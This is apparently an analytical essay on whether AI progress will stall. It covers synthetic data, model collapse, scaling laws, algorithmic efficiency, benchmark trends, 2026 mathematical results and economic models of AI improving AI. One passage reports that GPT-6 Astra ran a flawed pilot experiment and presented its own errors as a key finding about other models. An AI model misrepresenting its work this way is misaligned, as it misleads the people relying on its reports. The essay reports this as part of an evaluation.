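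In all three projects, the models that wrote the text had been trained on far larger collections. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to write training text for models of 3 billion or fewer. That is a good way to make small models, but a frontier lab has no bigger model to use. Qin and colleagues also expect paraphrasing to become ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above, although their paraphraser was quite weak. Commercial practice gives more reason for optimism. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, organisations including xAI and the makers of China's Kimi models have put substantial compute into rephrasing text.

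### Model collapse

If models learn from the output of earlier models, errors might build up. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it generate an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations. Later models were worse at predicting the original text and sometimes wrote things the first model would never have written.

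This happens partly because rare material disappears. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a million, and a model writes a million sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contain the fact, in which case the next model can't learn it. After enough rounds, only the most common material is left.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of the same kind of loop on a collection of simple children's stories. The error rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, as it had for Shumailov and colleagues, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data.

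Adding data also makes the dataset bigger, which could have explained the difference. So they tried a growing dataset that contained only synthetic text, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the original data made the difference. A simplified mathematical version shows why. If new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount of error, and the total 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit. If data accumulate, the total is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65.

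The two results are therefore compatible. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original data in each round. Labs still have the human text they collected years ago and have no reason to delete it, so the catastrophic version of model collapse is unlikely to cause a plateau.

Milder damage is harder to rule out. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and dismissed the most alarming predictions, but they took the loss of rare material seriously. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

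### From text to tasks and graders

Reinforcement learning does not need more human text, because the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks. But developers have to supply the tasks, the graders, and an environment for the model to work in, such as a copy of a company's software.

Some tasks take almost no work to make. The PleIAs team took about 3,000 arithmetic problems, changed the numbers at random and had a program recalculate the answers. But a task is useful for training only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. If every attempt gets the same score, there is nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, that chance falls to 0.1%. Developers therefore have to keep supplying harder tasks as models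 improve, and the starting ability that comes from pretraining still matters.

Longer tasks cost more to build. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs as long to write and test a task as to do it, 10,000 day-long tasks would cost $8 million, and 10,000 month-long tasks would cost about $170 million. Even $170 million is only 0.3% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, so cost alone would not stop a lab from buying them. But a million month-long tasks would cost $17 billion and take 83,000 years of expert work. Each attempt at a long task also uses a lot of compute and produces only one score, which affects the returns to reinforcement learning.

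Work that no program can grade, such as choosing a research question, is a greater difficulty. Human experts can judge it, but they are slow and sometimes disagree, and a model may learn to impress them without doing the work well.

Some kinds of real-world feedback are plentiful, while others are very scarce. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, and users' replies show whether an answer seemed helpful. But it may take a year to find out whether business advice was any good.

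### Whether human text sets a human limit

Some people argue that a model trained on human text can't surpass humans, because pretraining rewards it for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. On this view, even a perfect predictor would only imitate people, and more text of the same kind would only bring a model closer to perfect imitation.

Even without reinforcement learning, this argument is weaker than it looks. One model can combine the knowledge of specialists who have never read each other's work. Copying also doesn't always limit a model to the level of its source. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on both. The new model clearly outperformed the first. It gained no new facts about the world, since the human text was the same, but it learned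 more from that text.

The stronger reply comes from learning by trial, where results refute the claim that training on human text rules out superhuman performance in general. When a grader checks a proof or counts wins, its scores don't depend on how well people do, so it can reward a move that no human would have thought of. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, and AI has since surpassed the best human experts in parts of mathematics.

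They don't show that trial and error will work everywhere. It requires a grader that can recognise work better than any human's. When people do the grading, the model is limited by what they can judge rather than what they can produce. That limit is usually higher, but it may not be high enough. Villalobos and colleagues think models will probably have to learn from real-world observations and experiments to surpass human knowledge of the world. Experiments take time, and more chips can't always shorten them. If a model designed a better drug than any chemist could, its developers would still have to wait for the trial results before rewarding the model.

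## Experiments on algorithms and diminishing returns

When a developer trains larger and larger models with the same recipe, each further improvement costs more than the last. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, worked out the cost from the Chinchilla scaling law, assuming that the developer always strikes the best balance between parameters and text:

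training compute = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (error − 1.69)^6.5

The 1.69 is the minimum error, so only the part above it can shrink. Cutting that part in equal steps quickly becomes expensive:

| Error above the minimum | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase on the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 × 10²¹ | |
| 0.4 | 2.1 × 10²² | 4-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 6.5-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 14-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 90-fold |

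Halving this part of the error always takes about 90 times as much compute. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, each halving takes almost three years. If compute stopped growing, only a better training recipe could reduce the error much further.

### Error and ability

A model's error at predicting text doesn't directly measure what the model can do, and a small reduction in that error may matter a great deal. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. It will complete the task 37% of the time, but at 99.5% per step it will complete it 61% of the time. Halving the failure rate also doubles the length of task that the model completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

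This is only an analogy, because prediction error is not a failure rate per step. Returns do look steadier on scales of ability, although equal gains still require multiplying the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that every tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's ECI score by about 15 points, roughly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.

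Lower error also doesn't always bring more ability. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared the training recipes of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX. The NeoX recipe gave a lower error on unseen web text but, in the largest runs, a worse score on question-answering tests. Noise in the tests may explain the difference. Even so, a scaling law for error alone can't predict when ability will stall.

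### How fast methods improve

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency in two main ways. Some pick a level of capability and track how much less compute later models need to reach it. Others fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) used over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months). Efficiency therefore almost tripled each year, though growth in compute contributed even more to progress.

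That estimate covers only pretraining. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho guessed that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year across the whole training process, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

The estimates vary so much partly because labs rarely disclose their training compute, which leaves few models to compare. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a 240-million-fold improvement in efficiency per year. The statistical models usually assume that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho says could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

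Some efficiency gains also help only developers behind the frontier. DistilBERT, a small model distilled from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed to reach modest capability fell by up to 8,000-fold. But at the frontier, compute grew almost 5,000-fold while methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times as efficient. Compute therefore doubled about twelve times and the efficiency of shared methods about three times, so frontier progress could slow substantially if it had to rely on better methods.

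### Gains that grow with scale

A 10-fold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is almost six years older. Ho finds this odd because the two models' designs are quite similar. Gundlach and colleagues had noticed a similar puzzle in the 2024 estimate, which implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They ran experiments to find out where that gain came from.

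They began with a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. They changed one component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

| Newer choice | Older or simpler choice | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a method for updating parameters | SGD, a simpler method | 1.67-fold |
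| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Various timetables for shrinking the updates | | Under 1.05-fold |

When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, not the 3.55-fold expected from multiplying the losses measured separately. They suggest that an old component reduces efficiency more in a modern design than it did in designs of its own time.

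In total, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. Adding published estimates for improvements outside the experiments, including better training data, raised the total to about 76-fold, which was still nearly 300 times too small.

The missing gains appeared when the researchers varied model size. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The fitted curves imply that the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. But a Transformer with 2017-style components improved with scale almost as quickly as a modern one, so the later refinements gave much the same benefit at every size.

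The second improvement that depended on scale was Chinchilla's balance between parameters and text. An earlier rule, from 2020, put most extra compute into parameters. With ten times the compute, a developer who followed it would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. The imbalance increases as models grow, and so does the gain from correcting it.

These results, extended to a typical large model of 2023 trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, give a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the better balance a factor of 3.7, and everything else combined a factor of only 2.6. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations might give a gain of about 20-fold.

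Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from one, the Transformer, whose benefits grew as budgets did. The measured pace of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The series seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers.

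These numbers are extrapolated a long way, because the largest experiments used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 2023 models. Changing the difference in slope between the two curves by 25% gives a total between 485-fold and about 36,000-fold, although the two scale-dependent improvements still account for most of it. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs.

The dependence on scale could be even stronger than they found. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grew with compute, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other. But Ho points out that models improved a lot in the year before he wrote, even though training compute grew little, so scale can't explain all of the improvement.

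### If training compute stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues use two simple formulas to show why this matters. In the usual one, capability is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. The other is an extreme case of dependence on scale:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here, better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. Suppose both start at 10 and double every year. Either formula gives a capability of 100 at first, then 400, then 1,600, so we could not tell from past progress which is right. If *T* then stays at 40 while *A* keeps doubling, capability still doubles every year under the first formula. Under the second, it stays at 1,600, which is *T*², however good the algorithms become, so a chip shortage would cause a plateau.

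Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this bleak conclusion. Labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because their growing compute led them to look for such methods. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than they had, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, labs would have more reason to look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic researchers already do. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change.

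Experiments on scarce text offer a partial precedent. Kim and colleagues tried to save text instead of compute, and estimated a fivefold saving from two old techniques. It is unknown whether a deliberate search would save as much compute. The results of small experiments would be harder to trust, because many ideas that look good in small runs fail in large ones, according to a researcher who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

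The level at which compute stopped growing would matter too. Forethought argues that each increase in compute makes new methods worthwhile, and that researchers need time to find them. If compute froze soon after a big increase, researchers might still have many improvements to discover.

### The case that data did most of the work

AI researcher Beren Millidge instead credits better training data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having almost the same design and training method. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares Llama 2 to a child who takes an exam unprepared, and Qwen3 to one whose parents have drilled them for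 it since birth.

Labs also pay experts to write questions, answers and examples of reasoning. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at about $1 billion each, mostly from big AI labs. This approach reminds him of the expert systems of the 1980s. If models need experts to spell out each skill, he argues, they still lack the learning ability that general intelligence requires, and covering all human work this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

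He admitted that he had no detailed evidence and suggested training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han did something close to this in 2026. They took recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained models with different combinations using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they increased efficiency about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the usual estimates.

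This supports Millidge, but only for small models. Patel and Han think that careful filtering matters most when a network has little spare capacity, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything. They add that better recipes may have helped less by saving compute than by making huge training runs possible, because they kept those runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. They did not test reinforcement learning or machine-written text, which are central to Millidge's argument.

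If Millidge is right, a freeze in training compute would do less harm than the second formula suggests, because labs could keep improving their data. However, most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selections from the same collection of web pages, and the gains from filtering a fixed collection are limited. Further gains would depend on new material, such as expert examples and tasks for reinforcement learning.

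### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one chip) on experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model that was learning mathematics. The share of unseen problems it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

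*p* = *p*₀ + (*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*₀) / (1 + (*H*/*X*)^*B*)

Here *p*₀ is the success rate at the start, *p*ₘₐₓ is the success rate at which the curve levels off, *X* is the compute used so far, and *H* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. *B* sets the steepness of the curve and was about 2 for their best recipe. At that steepness, doubling the compute from *H* brings the model to 80% of its possible gain, and doubling it again brings it to 94%.

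The curve flattens predictably. In the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second. But other choices can raise the level at which it flattens. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised that level from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Letting the model write longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a better final result. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

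Khatri and colleagues also found that with small batches, the model kept improving on problems like those it had trained on while its scores on other tests stopped rising. Their curve would not show this stall.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with one that never flattens, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve that never flattens, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off. The two curves had often been nearly identical over the first 200 steps, so a lab may not be able to predict a slowdown until it has paid for more training.

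Labs have also increased this kind of training unusually quickly because they started with so little. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. From 3.75%, a lab could increase reinforcement-learning compute about 27-fold before it matched pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget does.

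### Returns to inference compute

A lab can also spend more on running a model. Ho estimates that on some mathematics and science benchmarks, the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from about ten times the training compute. They were also much more expensive to run.

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model try a problem many times. Cheng and colleagues tested this on BoxNet, a set of planning problems. Before reinforcement learning, their model solved an average of 3.8% of the problems on its first try. If all the problems had been equally hard, the model would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 tries, but it solved only 34%. It must have had almost no chance of solving most of the others on any single try. Extra tries also help little unless a person or program can recognise the right answer.

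Training can change how much those extra attempts help. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the same model solved 9.9% of BoxNet problems on the first try and 51% within 1,024 tries. On mathematics itself, though, Cheng and colleagues more often found that training increased the number of problems models solved on the first try but reduced the number they solved within 1,024. Reinforcement learning had made the models rely on fewer strategies, which helped on most problems but hurt on those that needed an unusual approach.

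Returns can also diminish quickly when AI agents do research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, which people had already worked hard to optimise. On a task like that, a lab would gain little by paying the same agents to search for longer, though a better model might find improvements they missed.

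## What released models show about a slowdown

If a shortage of chips, text or ideas were already holding AI back, new models would be improving on old ones more slowly than before. Neither the ECI nor METR's time horizons showed such a slowdown by December 2026, although the time horizons were no longer informative by then.

### The two trends

The best score on the ECI has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work on a problem at length before answering. Models without this training gained about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025.

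On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the usual pace, a five-point gain takes about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record the following week.

These scores are approximate. Claude Fable 5, the leader in June, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, or about three months of progress in either direction. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new results come in. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three points lower than in November.

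Extending the trend from models released up to June gives a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range. But the trend uses scores from 1 September, so recalculation may account for some of the difference. The new record is good evidence against a slowdown but only weak evidence for an acceleration.

METR's latest estimate, made in January 2026 with a revised set of tasks, was that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (METR, 2026). The old tasks had given 165 days, with an interval from 129 to 211, so changing the tasks made progress look about a quarter faster. Measured since 2019, the doubling time was about 196 days with either set.

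The two measures give similar estimates of the recent pace. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every 130 days.

METR has seen no sign of time horizons growing more slowly, but it can no longer measure the best models well. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4. On the trend, time horizons take more than eight months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end. METR most recently added a model on 8 May 2026, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no further update by 6 October. A slowdown in the second half of 2026 would therefore not have appeared in METR's time horizons.

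### Earlier declarations of a wall

People have announced the end of rapid progress several times since 2022. Three of these announcements can be compared with the ECI:

| Occasion | Best ECI score at the time | Best score later |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on OpenAI's Orion, November 2024 | 136.6 | 150.3 after a year |
| Release of GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 162.5 after a year |
| Zitron's *AI Is Slowing Down*, June 2026 | 161.7 | 174 after five months |

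The first came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and the index is too uncertain before 2023 to test it. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 article in the magazine Nautilus, Marcus argued that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding. He thought AI might already be approaching diminishing returns, because larger models wrote more fluently without becoming more trustworthy. He recommended combining neural networks with programs that follow symbolic rules.

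OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and the best ECI score has risen by almost 48 points since then. Marcus was wrong about how much further neural networks could go. He had a better case that size alone would not be enough, since labs later relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Lean, a symbolic program, also checked every step of many of the best AI proofs of 2026, though neural networks found the proofs. His complaint about trustworthiness is somewhat weaker now. The business professor Ethan Mollick writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that simple errors and made-up facts are no longer the main problem with the best models.

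In November 2024, The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's next big model, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees found it no more reliable at coding. The same month, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, the best result for a model without reasoning training, but OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. The reports were right that gains from pretraining were slowing. They also described OpenAI's move towards reasoning models, so the idea that AI as a whole had hit a wall came largely from readers. The ECI rose by almost 14 points over the next year.

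GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Marcus called it underwhelming, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better. GPT-5 scored less than three points above o3, which OpenAI had released in April, but it was within a tenth of a point of the long-run trend. The jump looked small because OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4, each of which made part of the gain. GPT-5 was 24 points ahead of GPT-4, released 29 months earlier. The frontier rose another 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5.

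In *AI Is Slowing Down* (8 June 2026), the writer Ed Zitron argued that AI couldn't afford to slow down, because it needed at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030. He put the cost of 190 GW of planned data centres at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but at the $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt he cites, it would be $15 trillion to $19 trillion. He also said that Anthropic needed to reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for its computing.

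Zitron's title has held up poorly as a claim about capability. Anthropic released Fable 5 the next day, and the record rose by about 12 points in five months. His worries about money have more support, since some developers found it harder to borrow and Anthropic's growth slowed. Anthropic needs to grow only about 2.6-fold from its third-quarter rate to reach $174 billion a year, but that target is now too low, because by November its spending commitments were more than twice the $375 billion that Zitron had counted for computing. Whether the industry can earn enough by 2030 is still unknown.

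### Proofs and codebreaking

AI improved most in mathematics in 2026. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the research-level problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 later solved about 75% and Fable 5 about 88%. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra reached 98%.

AI also solved problems that no mathematician had been able to. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, came out that month. The hypothesis is about the distribution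 of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

These were part of a much larger set of results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Finding a counterexample can be easier than proving a general statement, but counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

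In theoretical computer science, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November. Its system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem means that for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

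Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, which reduces the attacker's work to its square root, for example from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

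Results like these are hard to reconcile with a plateau in mathematical reasoning. They also come from fields where answers can be checked without trusting whoever produced them. Lean can verify a proof, and cryptographers can test an attack. Checking still takes work, though. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, notes that the written version of the Yang–Mills proof runs to 1,147 pages and was still unreleased on 12 November. AI can do some of the checking. According to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026), Anthropic took 30 hours to build a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved in the 1990s.

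### Paid and open-ended work

Progress has been rapid in some practical work too. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge their work at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

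The success rate rose 16-fold in 13 months. It can't keep multiplying at this pace, because another 16-fold rise would take it far above 100%. AI still failed on almost 60% of the projects, but if its practical ability had stalled, the success rate would have stayed roughly flat.

Epoch AI found a larger gap when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and running pilot experiments, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

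Some of the mistakes showed poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. Models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis.

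*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that both models also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. Open-ended ability may still be improving, because a model can go from meeting 30% of the requirements to 90% and still produce work that an employer has to correct. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

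The two tests also measure different things. A freelance client has to describe a project well enough for a stranger to do it, whereas an employee is expected to pick up unwritten standards. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between checkable and open-ended work, and the newest models score near chance when choosing between research proposals. But there is only weak evidence that AI is stalling on everything outside mathematics and code, with scores on the Remote Labor Index doubling within months.

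Even fields where work can be checked don't advance at the same pace. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, a difference of about five months of progress. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra's successor led a new benchmark of 206 tasks, from chip design to law, but was also weak at software engineering.

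This unevenness helps explain why people keep thinking AI progress has stalled. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for long and difficult tasks but says it is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Someone who uses AI only for recipes and emails could reasonably conclude that it has stopped improving.

### What a smooth curve can hide

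GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which leaves almost no room for improvement, so scores on that test will soon plateau whether or not AI keeps improving. New benchmarks replace the old ones, but their quality varies. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI published four benchmark reviews in October 2026 and graded three of the benchmarks as flawed. Developers can also train models to do well on popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

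All these gains came while the inputs were growing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 ECI points, so the 5-fold yearly growth in compute would account for about 10 of the 14 points gained each year. Compute has not stopped growing since the index began, so the trend can't show what would happen if it did.

High scores also depend on inference compute. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It used almost four times as many tokens as the median model. If chips became scarce, the best models could keep setting records while fewer customers could afford to run them with that much compute.

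Growth can also look steadily exponential when a limit is near. Suppose time horizons follow an S-shaped curve that begins with a doubling every 131 days. When they reach a tenth of their eventual maximum, their growth rate is still 90% of what it was at the start, and they double about every 145 days. METR's estimates are too imprecise to detect that difference. But 14 months later, horizons would be at half their maximum and their growth rate would be half what it was at the start. METR rejects S-shaped fits partly because tiny changes in the early data lead to very different estimates of the maximum.

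A supply limit could give even less warning. Today's models run on chips from factories that companies planned years ago, so a shortage of new factories might not affect released models for some time. Supply and demand data can reveal such a problem earlier. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, even as the ECI kept rising on trend.

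## Models of AI improving AI

AI models kept improving through 2026 while labs added more chips and researchers every year. If either ran short, AI might fill the gap by doing more of the research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems expand the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Such loops are common in technology. Better chips run better chip-design software, but chipmakers have still needed more and more engineers. Progress speeds up by itself only if each improvement boosts research by more than enough to offset the next one being harder to find.

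### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new ideas. Applied to AI, it is

yearly gain in *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *R* is research effort (for instance, the number of researchers) and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that labs can use each idea only once. They have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

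Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If the number of researchers stays the same, the top of this fraction is constant while the bottom grows, so progress slows. Efficiency grows at a steady rate only if labs keep adding researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors.

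The ratio *λ*/*β* is the return to research, or how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. At a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice the effort, and at 0.5 it takes four times the effort.

### When the loop accelerates

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the simplest version of the model, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. The extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ*, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^*β*. If *λ* is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency makes growth 23% faster when *β* is 0.5 and 13% slower when *β* is 1. Progress accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if the return to research is above 1.

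People still do part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. The growth rate of efficiency is its yearly gain divided by its current level, so when efficiency rises by 1%, the growth rate rises only if the yearly gain rises by more than 1%. The total elasticity of the yearly gain with respect to efficiency therefore has to exceed one.

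Higher efficiency affects the yearly gain in two ways. The direct effect has an elasticity of 1 − *β*. The other effect goes through AI: higher efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models add research effort. To find the strength of this chain, one multiplies the elasticities of its steps. The condition is therefore

(1 − *β*) + *λ* × *ε* × *κ* > 1

where *κ* is how strongly efficiency raises capability and *ε* is how strongly capability raises research effort. Rearranging gives

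(*λ*/*β*) × *ε* × *κ* > 1

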